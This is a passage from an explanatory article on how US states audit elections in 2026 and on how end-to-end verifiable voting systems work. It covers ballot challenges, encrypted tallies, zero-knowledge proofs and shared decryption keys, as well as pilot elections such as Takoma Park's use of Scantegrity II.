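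It is hard to tell from a distance whether Georgia kept to this order in May. Homan's report appeared at 4:07 that afternoon and doesn't include the time of the roll, so the hash may have been published before or after it. Someone in the room with a phone could have checked. For the 2022 audit, officials said only that they published the hash before counties began counting. That timing stops counters from steering their counts toward the machine's number, but it doesn't stop someone from altering the tallies after learning the seed.

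Workers in all 159 counties then counted 706 batches, four or five per county on average, by reading the words printed on the ballots. Anyone could watch. Fulton County's *Risk Limiting Audit Notice* (2026) gave the address and opening hours a month ahead. An observer who stands close enough can keep their own tally of a batch and compare it with the machine's tally when the file is published. No one person can watch all 706 batches, so observers have to rely on one another, as they do on election night.

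According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026), the hand counts agreed with the machines more than 99% of the time and confirmed both outcomes. The size of the differences compared with the margin is more informative than that percentage. The office also released a summary of the audit data, which someone with the statistical skill could use to recompute the risk.

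### The larger audit in November

In June 2026 Georgia's legislature passed a law that greatly expanded the list of contests officials must audit. According to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, the list now includes every contest for Congress, governor, lieutenant governor, secretary of state and attorney general, plus one more statewide contest that political leaders choose by vote. The law caps the risk limit at 6% in 2026 and at 5% from 2028.

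The midterm audit that followed covered 20 contests, 14 of them for seats in the US House of Representatives. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reported a hand count of 1,050,204 ballots. Workers checked many ballots for more than one contest, making about 1.5 million separate checks, and roughly 300 did not match the machine results. The table compares this audit with the state's earlier audits that year, described in the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) and *Audits Confirm 100% Accuracy in Special Election Runoff Outcome* (2026).

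| Georgia audit, 2026 | Contests | Batches counted by hand | Agreement with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| May primary | 2 | 706 | over 99% |
| June runoff | 2 | 401 | over 99.99% |
| August special runoff | 1 | 37 | no differences |
| November general election | 20 | 600 | 99.98% |

The people rolling the dice in November were state employees picked at random, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Who rolls a fair die does not affect the statistics, but it may matter to someone who distrusts the state and would rather have a stranger roll it, or roll it themselves.

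### Colorado and Pennsylvania

Colorado compares single ballots with their cast vote records, so its counties read far fewer ballots. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the procedure. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county must upload its manifest and its cast vote records, with the hash of each file. Before uploading, the county must check that the number of records matches the number of ballots in the manifest and that the records add up to its reported totals. The dice roll takes place three days later at a public meeting. The Secretary of State picks people at random from the audience to roll the die, and staff roll only if nobody turns up. The Secretary of State also let people follow the July 2026 meeting online.

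This settles the order that Georgia left unclear, though only partly for the public. Under the rule, the hashes go to the Secretary of State's office, which does not have to publish them before the roll. An outsider must therefore trust the office about when they arrived.

An observer can repeat the step from seed to sample at home. The rule requires a generator that Stark wrote, which joins the seed to the number 1 and hashes the result. The hash, read as a very large number, determines which ballot in the manifest is selected. The generator then does the same with 2, 3 and so on. For its 2025 audit, the Colorado Secretary of State's office published the seed roll by roll, beginning 5, 4, 0, 2, and described the selection as replicable in *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The risk limit that year was 3%, according to the office's *Risk-limit Set for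 the 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

Citizens also read the ballots. The chairs of the major parties in each county nominate voters to an audit board, which normally excludes the county clerk's staff. Two members from different parties fetch each ballot or watch staff fetch it. They then record the votes in every contest on it, and if they can't agree on what a voter meant, they record the disagreement. After the November 2026 election, Colorado reported that its audit had found no discrepancies caused by voting system errors, and that none had been found since its audits began in 2017, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). This doesn't rule out human errors, such as a board member entering the wrong name.

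Pennsylvania audited one contest from its 2026 primary, the Republican race for lieutenant governor, because no other statewide race was contested. Counties uploaded manifests and batch totals to Arlo, an open-source audit program. On 29 May, state staff rolled dice on a livestream. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *2026 Primary Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2026) gives the resulting seed and the 15 counties where Arlo selected batches. Viewers at home could compare the dice with the published digits, but only people in those counties could watch the ballots.

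### Boxes, seals and the ballots nobody lists

All of these checks start from the manifest. An observer can add up its entries and compare the sum with the number of ballots officials reported. But a box that nobody scanned or listed would be missing from both figures.

Auditors also can't tell how a ballot got into its box. Colorado's audit covers mail ballots that clerks have already accepted, so it does not test whether the clerks accepted and rejected the right ones. Griffiths (2026), in *Auditing the Audits*, points out that an audit cannot identify ballots that someone added, altered or destroyed before officials drew up the manifest.

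Seals and logs are meant to reveal tampering between the vote and the audit. Georgia requires a log of the seal numbers on ballot containers before and after the count. In Colorado the audit board must check that the seal on each container it opens has the number in the log. Anyone standing nearby can read the number. If it matches, nobody has replaced the seal since its number was logged, provided that nobody falsified the log and the seal is hard to copy. An observer at the audit can't check what happened before the first entry.

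These limits became a political argument in Colorado in November 2026, when Republicans in six counties refused to certify the results. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reported that the Boulder County party objected that the audit covered only contests won by wide margins. The party also objected that the canvass board, the local panel that certifies the count, could not verify custody, signature checks, system logs or software security. David Brown, a Boulder Republican who declined to sign, said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing.

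The county clerk, Molly Fitzpatrick, called the refusal a political stunt and an insult to the election judges of both parties. Amanda Gonzalez, the clerk in Jefferson County, said neither party there had raised concerns about the outcome, and that disagreeing with election law was different from finding a problem with the result. The refusals had no effect, because a majority of each board is enough and the state had certified the election on 27 November.

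Part of the Boulder complaint describes audits correctly. Auditing one contest doesn't confirm the result of another, and a sample large enough for a landslide may be much too small for a close race. Under Colorado's rule, the Secretary of State must consider closeness and public recommendations when choosing contests to audit, but need not choose the closest. The objection about software security is weaker, because the comparison with paper is meant to work whatever the software did. The parties also had more access to custody checks than the complaint suggests, because they nominate the people who check the seals. The audit doesn't cover signature checks.

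### Who checks a ballot that a machine printed?

The audit's remaining assumption is that the paper shows what the voter chose. In Georgia, a computer produces almost all of that paper. Voters at polling stations choose candidates on a touch screen, and the machine, called a ballot-marking device, prints a summary ballot. The ballot shows their choices in words for them to check and in a QR code for the scanner to count. People who vote by mail mark their ballots by hand. *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,038,067 summary ballots and 43,833 hand-marked ones in the May primary, so machines marked about 98% of the ballots.

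A 2024 law would have barred Georgia from using QR codes for the official count after 1 July 2026. The legislature postponed the change in June, according to the Associated Press report *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026). Capitol Beat, a Georgia news service, gives the new date as 1 January 2028. Voters in the November midterms therefore cast the same kind of ballot.

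Georgia's audits guard against a bad QR code because the people counting read the printed words. The audits can't detect a machine that puts the wrong name in both the code and the words, which only the voter could notice.

Bernhard and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, tested how often voters notice errors on their printed ballots. In a realistic polling place, 241 participants used real voting machines that the researchers had modified to put an error on every printed ballot. Without prompting, 40% looked over their ballots at all and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Both figures rose when poll workers told people to check, or when voters had a written list of the candidates they meant to choose. The researchers doubted that the improvement was enough to protect a close election in which everyone used the machines.

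If 100,000 people vote and hacked machines switch 1,000 of their votes from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by two points. At the 6.6% rate, about 66 voters would complain and get a fresh ballot, and the other 934 wrong votes would go into the box uncorrected. Voters in a real election may take more care than the participants, who were not choosing a government, or less care if they have no reason to suspect anything.

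The 66 complaints would not prove much either. *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) argues that a voter who spots a wrong name can correct their own ballot but can't show that the machine, rather than the voter, made the mistake. Officials who see a handful of complaints can't tell an attack from ordinary confusion. The paper concludes that audits cannot confirm outcomes where everyone votes on ballot-marking devices. Voters also make mistakes when marking ballots by hand, but a software fault can't push thousands of those mistakes in the same direction.

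Stark (2024) applied the argument to Georgia's 2020 presidential election and wrote that no procedure can limit the risk of a wrong outcome without a trustworthy record of the vote. Free Speech For People (2025), a US legal advocacy group, also says that Georgia's audits are not true risk-limiting audits.

Wallach (2019) replied in *On the Security of Ballot Marking Devices* that election offices can gain confidence in the machines through suitable auditing, so voters need not give up the machines' convenience and accessibility. The obvious way to audit them is to cast test votes on some machines during the election and check what they print. Malicious code may recognise a test, an old worry of Rivest's, but testing would still make an attack harder. For voters who can't mark paper unaided, there may be no better option than such a machine.

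The Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) reported discrepancies on 16 of the 2,038,067 summary ballots in May and on 143 of the 43,833 hand-marked ones. Raffensperger concluded that the machines were more accurate and more secure. But the figures measure whether two readings of the same paper agree, not whether the printed name was the one the voter touched. Two readings are bound to agree more often on printed text than on ovals filled in by hand. The gap is also smaller than it looks. Wilson and colleagues traced 69 of the 143 discrepancies to counties exporting two files at different times, which changed no votes, and the other 74 to differences over what voters had meant.

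### Counting the pictures

The discrepancies came from a second kind of audit, which Georgia runs alongside the hand counts. The scanners save an image of each ballot. Enhanced Voting, a company the state hired, collected the images from all 159 counties and used software to read the words on the summary ballots and the marks on the others. It then compared each reading with that ballot's cast vote record and confirmed the winners of all 1,785 contests.

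An audit of this kind finds small faults that a sample would probably miss. In Candler County, officials had removed a disqualified candidate from one machine's list but not from another's. The votes on 12 ballots shifted by one place, so a printed "Yes" on a local tax question counted as "No". In Fulton County, a scanner three times attached one ballot's record to a later ballot. In the June runoff in McDuffie County, the system recorded no vote on seven clearly marked ballots. None of these errors changed a winner.

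If officials put the images online, anyone could repeat such a count with software or by looking through one precinct's images. Volunteers in Humboldt County, California, did something similar in 2008. They ran the paper ballots through a separate scanner, published the images and counted them with their own program. They found that the official software had dropped 197 ballots.

Georgia's ballot images are weaker evidence because they come from the same scanners that counted the votes. Bernhard and other researchers showed in 2019 that software can alter ballot images automatically. Bernhard now works for Enhanced Voting and co-wrote the Georgia report, which acknowledges this weakness. Current voting systems do not sign their images cryptographically, so an auditor can't prove that a file is complete and unaltered. Wilson and colleagues call audits of the paper ballots themselves essential.

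Publishing images also puts some voters' secrecy at risk. The May primary had 16,003 ballot styles, each with its own combination of contests, for about 2.1 million ballots. The average was about 130 voters per style, and some styles must have had very few. If only one person in a precinct could have received a particular ballot style, the image of that ballot shows how they voted. Colorado requires counties to remove from their cast vote records any choices that people could trace to a voter, which leaves the public a slightly less complete set to count.

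### Critics of the audits

Griffiths, a former auditor, wrote *Auditing the Audits* for the Election Truth Alliance, a US group that disputes how well officials check elections. He compares elections with company accounts, where the person who designs a control may not also test it. In most places, the officials who run an election also certify it, and no national body licenses election auditors.

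He also thinks that officials use the word "audit" too loosely. Arizona, North Carolina and Wisconsin count a fixed share of ballots, which checks the equipment but was never designed to confirm a winner. By his count, 34 states neither ran nor piloted a risk-limiting audit in 2024. These are fair criticisms, though more of official announcements than of the statistics.

Griffiths reports that in Georgia's 2024 audit, Donald Trump had 62.06% of the votes in the audited batches but 50.86% in the certified result. He writes that this doesn't show a problem. The counters were comparing each batch with its own machine tally, so the batches need not resemble the state. Much of the gap is probably because Georgia has every county count some ballots, so small rural counties supply a larger share of the sample than of the statewide vote.

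The Carter Center, a non-profit that observes elections around the world, sent observers to Georgia's audits in 2020, 2022 and 2024. In Colorado, party nominees read the ballots themselves. Griffiths wants an independent auditor with the power to order more work, and neither arrangement provides one. The closest equivalent in Colorado is the Secretary of State, who can order further rounds or a full hand count but also certifies the election.

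Verified Voting considers it an open question whether audit results are binding in Georgia, so it is unclear what would happen if an audit there found a different winner from the one reported. In November 2020 the state counted every presidential ballot by hand. The winner was the same, but the hand count did not replace the reported totals. The promise of a risk limit depends on officials being required to accept the hand count.

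## How can an encrypted receipt show that a vote was counted?

An audit can confirm who won, but it doesn't show voters whether their own ballots were in the boxes. End-to-end verifiable voting lets them trace their ballots to the total through three checks, which *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) defines. A vote is cast as intended if the receipt correctly encodes the voter's choice, and recorded as cast if the encrypted vote appears unaltered on the public list. The votes are tallied as recorded if the announced result is the correct total of the votes on the list.

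According to *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016), voters in most systems check their own receipts and list entries, and anyone, including people who did not vote, can check the tally.

### From names to encrypted votes

A public list of names and votes would be easy to check but would end the secret ballot. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014), a pamphlet for election officials and other non-specialists, discusses posting each vote beside a pseudonym. Voters could still find their own lines, but a bully could force them to reveal their pseudonyms. Officials could also cheat by giving the same pseudonym to two people they expect to vote alike. Both voters would find the same line and believe their vote was counted, and the officials could use the spare line for a vote of their choosing.

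The pamphlet's solution is to post each voter's name beside an encrypted vote. This hides the votes from people reading the list, but voters can't read their own entries either, so they need another way to know that the machine encrypted the right choice. The votes also have to be added up without anyone reading them.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only someone with the secret key can decrypt it. A voting machine therefore needs only the public key, so stealing the machine doesn't give a thief the key to decrypt the list of encrypted votes.

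This small example uses ElGamal encryption, a common method. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing every result by 23 and keeping the remainder, so 2 to the power 5 is 9 instead of 32. The secret key is 3, and the public key is 2 to the power 3, which is 8. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret key by trying a few powers, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the key. ElectionGuard, a free toolkit that Microsoft started in 2018 to add end-to-end checks to existing voting equipment, uses a modulus of more than 1,200 digits (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024, *ElectionGuard*).

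To encrypt a yes or a no, the machine picks a random number and computes two numbers from it. The first is 2 raised to the random number. The second is 8 raised to the random number, doubled if the vote is yes. If a voter chooses yes and the random number is 4, the first is 16. For the second, 8 to the power 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is doubled to 4. The encrypted vote is (16, 4).

Someone with the secret key can undo this by raising 16 to the power 3, which also leaves 2. Dividing 4 by 2 gives 2, which stands for yes, while a no would have given 1.

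The random number stops people from recognising votes. Without it, every yes would look the same, and anyone could encrypt a yes with the public key and search the list for matches. A second yes, encrypted with the random number 3, becomes (8, 12) instead of (16, 4).

### Challenging the machine

A voter who sees (16, 4) on a receipt can't tell whether it encrypts a yes. Malicious software could encrypt a no and print that instead. *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing* (Benaloh, 2007) describes a way to detect this, called the ballot challenge.

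The voter makes their choices on the machine, which encrypts them and prints the encrypted vote, or a short code computed from it, on a paper receipt that stays behind a screen. The machine then asks whether to cast the ballot. If the voter answers yes, the machine adds a digital signature to show that the receipt came from that machine, then releases the paper. The voter returns to a poll worker, who records the encrypted vote. The voter can then take the receipt home.

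If the voter answers no, the machine has to open the ballot by printing the vote and the random number it used. Anyone can then repeat the encryption and compare the result with the receipt. In the example, a yes with the random number 4 should give (16, 4). If the software had encrypted a no instead, the hidden receipt would already show (16, 2), and no choice of random number turns (16, 2) into a yes. The machine would have to print either a no, which the voter would notice, or a yes that fails the comparison.

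Opening a ballot reveals the vote, so nobody can cast that ballot afterwards. The voter starts again and may challenge as many ballots as they like before casting one. They never open the ballot they cast, so they can trust it only because the software had to encrypt each ballot before the voter chose whether to challenge it.

If voters challenge one ballot in a hundred at random, software that alters 300 ballots has about a 5% chance of escaping every challenge. In the earlier example of 100,000 voters, reversing the 52–48 result took 2,001 switched votes, and the chance of switching that many unnoticed would be about one in 500 million. Benaloh estimates that at this rate of checking, malicious machines would be very unlikely to alter more than a few hundred ballots without being caught. That many could still decide a small town's election, but not one with 100 million voters.

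These odds depend on the software being unable to predict who will challenge. If it could identify a voter who never would, it could alter that ballot without risking a challenge. The machine therefore shouldn't be able to identify who is using it. This is hard to ensure because, in Benaloh's procedure, voters carry a card from the poll worker to the machine to bring up the right ballot. A corrupt poll worker could give a different kind of card to people who seemed unlikely to challenge, and the software could detect the difference. Observers and officials can also make challenges throughout the day, which makes any prediction less reliable.

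Challenges also help when a ballot-marking device prints the wrong name and voters can't prove that they touched the right one. A voter who challenges a ballot and sees a no may insist that they pressed yes, and officials may not believe them. But a challenged ballot isn't counted as a vote, so it doesn't have to be secret. Benaloh and colleagues suggest testing randomly chosen machines with dummy votes while people watch and film. Software that often records votes wrongly would soon be filmed doing it.

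Other systems check the voting device differently, for example by sending the voter a code to compare with a printed sheet. *A Study of Mechanisms for End-to-End Verifiable Online Voting* (Moser, Müller and colleagues, 2024), written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, concluded that no single method suits every election.

### Finding the ballot on the list

After the election, the voter checks that the code on their receipt appears on the public list. For this check to prove anything, *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) requires that anyone can read the list, nobody can remove or change an entry, the list stays available, and everyone sees the same version. If voters could be shown different versions, officials could show each voter a list that includes their ballot but count the votes from another list.

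The list is usually a web page. Candidates and newspapers can keep their own copies, which makes it harder to show different people different versions. ElectionGuard can also link the ballots from one machine, so that each receipt code depends on the one before it. If someone later changes a ballot, every code after it on that machine changes too, and any of those later voters might notice. Without the links, only the voter whose ballot was changed could notice.

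Not every voter needs to check the list for their receipt. If someone deleted 500 ballots and one voter in fifty, chosen at random, checked the list, the chance that nobody would notice is about one in 24,000. If nobody checks, the list is no evidence that all the ballots are there.

Voters could also print fake receipts and falsely claim that their votes are missing. The machine's digital signature is meant to prevent this, since a forger can't produce a valid one. But malicious software could print an invalid signature on a receipt and then drop the ballot, so that the voter's real receipt would look forged. Benaloh and colleagues therefore want voters to be able to check signatures before leaving the polling station, perhaps with a phone.

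A receipt also can't show whether officials added ballots for people who stayed at home. If the published list of ballots includes voters' names, those people or their neighbours can spot the false entries. If local rules allow only numbers, observers can compare the length of the list with the number of people who signed in. Officials still decide who is entitled to vote.

### Adding votes that nobody has read

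With ElGamal encryption, anyone can add the votes on the list without decrypting them. Suppose three people vote yes, no and yes.

| Vote | Random number | Entry on the public list |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | (16, 4) |
| No | 5 | (9, 16) |
| Yes | 3 | (8, 12) |
| Product of the three entries | | (2, 9) |

The last row comes from multiplying the first numbers together, then the second numbers, and taking the remainder of each product after dividing by 23. The first product, 16 × 9 × 8, is 1,152, which leaves 2, and the second, 4 × 16 × 12, is 768, which leaves 9. Anyone can do this from the list, without a key.

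Multiplying the entries adds the votes because each yes put one factor of 2 into its entry and each no put in none. The product has one factor of 2 for every yes, still hidden by the combined random numbers. To remove them, the holder of the secret key raises the first number, 2, to the power 3, which gives 8, and then divides 9 by 8. Modulo 23, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8 × 3 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 9 × 3 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4. Since 4 is 2 squared, there were two yes votes and one no, and the officials decrypted only this total.

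The last step is to work out which power of 2 the answer is. Even with millions of votes, a computer can do this quickly because the exponent can't exceed the number of votes. In a contest with several candidates, the ballot holds a separate encrypted 1 or 0 for each, and officials add up each candidate's column.

This method would be easy to abuse if ballots could hold numbers other than 0 and 1. Suppose a fourth voter sends in (2, 4), which looks like any other entry but encrypts minus one. Multiplying it into the total gives (4, 13), which decrypts to a single yes, so the fourth voter has cancelled someone else's vote. A ballot that held 5 would count as five votes. Each ballot therefore has to come with a proof that it holds 0 or 1, without revealing which.

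### Proving a fact without revealing the reason

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Keeler and Smyth illustrate it with a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds one ball in each hand, puts both behind their back, and brings them out again, either swapped or not. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the friend has good reason to believe that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

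The proof works because you can't know in advance what the friend will do. If you could, you could give the right answers even with two identical balls. Election proofs replace the friend with a hash, a short code like the one Georgia computes from its tally file. The prover first commits to part of the proof, and the hash of that part determines which question the prover must answer. Nobody can control the hash, so it is about as unpredictable as the friend. The finished proof goes on the public list, where anyone can check it at any time.

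To prove that a ballot holds 0 or 1, the voting software answers two questions, one for the claim "this holds 0" and one for "this holds 1". The questions are numbers that must add up to a number fixed by the hash, so the software can choose only one of them. For a yes vote, it picks a question for the false claim "this holds 0" that lets it fake the answer. That fixes the other question, which it can answer only because the ballot does hold 1. A reader sees two valid answers and can't tell which is fake. If the ballot held minus one, both claims would be false, and the software could fake only one answer.

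Officials also have to prove that they decrypted the total correctly. In the example, dividing by 16 instead of 8 would have given one yes vote instead of two. A similar proof shows that they used the secret key that matches the public key, without revealing the secret key.

ElectionGuard's designers tried to make these proofs simple enough that writing a program to check them would be a reasonable project for a first programming class. Benaloh and colleagues argue that when two such programs disagree, a report of an error should count only if it includes evidence specific enough for people to confirm by hand. One program that provides such evidence is enough to overturn a result, whatever the others report.

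### Who holds the secret key

Anyone with the whole secret key could decrypt each entry on the list, so election organisers divide the key among trustees. In the example, one trustee could hold 1 and another 2. They publish 2 to the power 1 and 2 to the power 2, which are 2 and 4, and the product of these, 8, is the public key. To decrypt the total, each trustee raises the encrypted total's first number to the power of their own share, and they multiply the results. Neither trustee learns that the full key is 3.

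The trustees protect the secrecy of votes. If they all conspired, they could read every vote on the list, but they couldn't announce a false total without failing the decryption proof. Moser and colleagues stress that dividing the key achieves little unless the trustees are independent of one another. Three employees of the same election office would probably be a poor choice.

Dividing the key also creates more ways to lose it. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for academic cryptographers, had to throw out its own election. The election ran on Helios, an online voting system, and all three trustees had to take part in decryption. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his share of the key. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's statement that it was "technically impossible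 for us to obtain or verify the final outcome". According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had apparently worried more about trustees colluding than about losing access to the result.

The association ran the election again with a key that any two of the three trustees could use. In the standard method, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each trustee gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. With more complicated curves, organisers can require three trustees out of five, or any other number. The drawback of the association's new arrangement is that any two trustees can now work together to read people's votes.

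### Shuffling the ballots instead

Adding the encrypted votes works when the result is a sum, but not when officials have to eliminate candidates and transfer ballots, as in the ranked elections described earlier. In those elections, officials need to see each ballot without knowing whose it is, so they shuffle the encrypted ballots before decrypting them.

Several operators take turns putting the ballots in a random order and re-encrypting each one, so that it looks different but holds the same vote. In the example, multiplying the no vote (9, 16) by another encrypted 0, such as (4, 18), gives (13, 12), which is still a no. After the last shuffle, the trustees decrypt each ballot and publish the votes in their new order. As long as one operator keeps their order secret, nobody can trace a vote back to a name.

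The operators also have to prove that they didn't replace any votes, without revealing the order. One way is for each operator to make and publish twenty extra shuffles of the ballots they received. For each extra shuffle, a coin toss decides whether the operator must show how it came from the incoming ballots or how it matches the outgoing ones, because showing both would reveal the order. If the operator had replaced a vote, no extra shuffle could match both the incoming and outgoing ballots, so each toss would have an even chance of exposing the fraud. A cheating operator would pass all twenty tosses about once in a million attempts.

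Shuffling reveals more than adding because it lets everyone see the individual ballots. When voters rank many candidates, a vote buyer could demand an unusual order of the minor candidates and then look for it among the published votes. ElectionGuard's designers chose to add the votes, partly because election officials were reassured to hear that nobody would ever decrypt a cast ballot.

### Scantegrity II: a code on a paper ballot

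In the designs described so far, a machine encrypts the vote in front of the voter. *Scantegrity II* (Chaum, Carback and colleagues, 2009) describes a system with no computer in the voting booth. Officials do the cryptography before and after the election, and the voter needs only paper and a special pen.

The ballot looks like an ordinary one, with an oval beside each candidate. When the voter fills in an oval, the ink in the pen reacts with the paper and a short code, such as 7K, appears inside the oval. A voter who wants to check the election copies the code onto a slip at the bottom of the ballot. Within several minutes the code darkens too and disappears, so nothing readable on the ballot connects it to the slip. A poll worker detaches the slip and feeds the ballot into an ordinary scanner with the choices covered. The worker then uses another pen to reveal two serial numbers on the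 slip, which the voter takes home.

After the polls close, the voter enters a serial number on the election website and sees the code for the oval that the scanner recorded as marked. If it matches the code from the voter's ballot, say 7K, the scanner recorded the right oval. The website doesn't name the candidate, and an outsider can't tell the vote from the code because the codes differ from ballot to ballot. On another ballot, 7K might stand for the other candidate or not appear at all.

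Only the officials' table shows which candidate each code on each ballot stands for. Officials publish cryptographic commitments to the table before the election, so they can't reassign a code to a different candidate once they know how people voted. Trustees each hold a share of the keys that protect the table.

The printer could still cheat by swapping the codes for Alice and Bob on some ballots. A vote for Alice would then reveal the code the table assigns to Bob. The voter would find the same code on the website, but the vote would go to Bob. To catch this, voters and observers can take ballots from the pile, fill in every oval and later compare all the codes with the website, which shows the candidate for each code on these ballots only. Nobody can vote with these ballots. Like the ballot challenge, this works only if nobody can predict which ballots people will pick.

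To count the votes, officials turn the published codes back into candidates. They have to prove they did this correctly without revealing the table, so before the election they commit to several separately shuffled copies of it. After the election, auditors choose at random which parts of the copies officials must open. Each additional copy makes undetected cheating less likely.

The invisible ink also helps officials deal with false complaints. In an earlier version of the system, all the codes were visible, so a voter could cite the code beside another candidate and claim the website was wrong. In Scantegrity II, voters see only the codes for the ovals they fill in, so anyone inventing a complaint has to guess a code. With 676 possible two-letter codes, about seven of 5,000 invented complaints would be right by chance. Benaloh and colleagues also expect a handful of lucky guesses among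 thousands of false complaints. A larger number of correct codes missing from the website would be strong evidence of an error or fraud.

If a voter leaves a contest blank, someone with access to the ballot could fill in an oval later, and the voter would have no code to check. Chaum and colleagues therefore prefer ballots with a "none of the above" option and scanners that return any ballot with a contest left blank. They also assume that nobody can read the hidden codes with equipment brought into the booth. The paper ballots remain, so officials can still count them by hand.

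### Why a receipt must not prove how someone voted

A receipt that showed the voter's choice would make checking much simpler, but it would bring back the vote-selling and pressure that the secret ballot prevents. Cryptographers call a system receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted.

Encryption alone doesn't stop voters from proving how they voted. Anyone who knows that the random number behind (16, 4) was 4 can show that the vote was a yes. ElectionGuard permanently erases the number when the voter casts the ballot and reveals it only for a challenged ballot, which doesn't count. Benaloh wants votes encrypted on machines that election authorities control, because voters who used their own laptops could keep the random number and sell it along with the vote.

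A buyer could also encrypt a vote for the chosen candidate at home, give it to a voter to cast, and watch for it on the public list. Poll workers can stop this by accepting only ballots signed by a machine in the polling station. Each signature also includes a number from the card the poll worker gave the voter, so one person can't use a machine to make ballots for other people to cast.

The receipt stays hidden until the voter decides whether to cast or challenge the ballot, so that a vote buyer can't make that decision depend on the receipt's code. Otherwise, the buyer could tell a voter to choose Alice, then cast the ballot if its code is odd and challenge it if the code is even. A voter who secretly chose Bob would be safe if the code was odd. If it was even, they would have to open a ballot showing Bob or make a second ballot for Alice. If the second code was also even, they could open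 that ballot and cast the first, but if it was odd, they would be caught. Each disobedient voter would face a one-in-four chance of exposure, which Benaloh thought was enough to make most people comply.

None of these measures helps someone who votes at home while another person watches. Some online voting proposals let people cast a fake vote to satisfy the person pressuring them and replace it later, but Keeler and Smyth treat this protection as a stronger requirement than receipt-freeness.

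The public list could also reveal votes years later. ElGamal encryption keeps votes secret because ordinary computers cannot do the calculation needed to break it, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. Anyone who had saved the list could then read every vote on it, perhaps beside the voters' names. Moser and colleagues report feasible ways to keep votes permanently hidden from people who check the election, without weakening the checks.

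## What happened when voters were given receipts, and how many checked them?

All of these systems depend on some voters checking their votes. Few public elections have tested whether they will. Haney and colleagues list four in the United States, all small: Takoma Park, Maryland (2009); Fulton, Wisconsin (2020); Preston, Idaho (2022); and College Park, Maryland (2023). Since 2013, Estonia has offered a different kind of check to a much larger group of online voters.

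### Takoma Park

Takoma Park, a city of about 17,000 people next to Washington, D.C., elected its mayor and council on 3 November 2009 with Scantegrity II, the system in which a special pen reveals a code inside the oval. *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park*, by Carback, Chaum and colleagues, reports that this was the first binding election in which any government used an end-to-end system with a secret ballot. Turnout was 1,728, just under 16% of registered voters.

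Voters had three days to look up their codes and complain. In that time people checked about 66 ballots on the election website, almost 4% of those cast. The total later reached 81, so about 15 people checked too late for a complaint to count. A few others checked their codes against copies on auditors' websites.

Many voters had not realised that they could check, and some had skipped the instructions because they already knew how to vote. To check, they had to copy three-digit codes onto a card before handing in the ballot. Fewer people seemed unaware after the team began announcing the option at the door. Mail voters had no codes to check, because the city didn't want to post special pens to so few people.

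The checks produced one complaint. A voter had written down a 0 where the website showed an 8, and he said a less trusting person would think this proved the vote had been altered. After the deadline, officials revealed all the codes on every ballot cast, and two outside cryptographers, Ben Adida and Filip Zagórski, confirmed that the codes matched the commitments made before the election. The voter had probably misread the digit.

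Adida and Zagórski also checked the tally and published their programs for others to run. Benlog's *Takoma Park* (2009) describes how Adida regenerated the list of codes so that voters could check their ballots against a copy the organisers did not control. To test the printing, Lillie Coney of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, took about fifty unused ballots during election day, exposed every code on them and kept copies. When officials later published the candidates matching those codes, they all agreed with her copies.

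A hand count found 48 valid votes for mayor, out of 1,681, that both the scanners and the receipts had missed. The voters had marked outside the oval, which Takoma Park's law accepts. Looking up a code would probably not have helped them, since a mark beside the oval reveals little or no code to compare.

The city used Scantegrity again in 2011, with an extension called Remotegrity that let absentee voters return their ballots electronically. Remotegrity was designed to let voters detect whether malicious software on their computers or a corrupt election office had changed their ballots, and prove it to others without revealing their votes.

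### Three elections with ElectionGuard

In Fulton, 398 people voted in February 2020 on machines that printed a paper ballot and a separate slip with a tracking code. Microsoft (2020) reports that a poll worker who had voted there typed in his code on election night and found his ballot. The next morning the company invited voters back for coffee and doughnuts, and everyone who tried to check succeeded. Microsoft did not say how many came. Even a large number would reveal little about how many voters would check in ordinary elections, where they are not offered food to come back.

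The official result came from a hand count, which at first differed from the ElectionGuard tally by one vote. Poll workers then found a ballot in the wrong pile.

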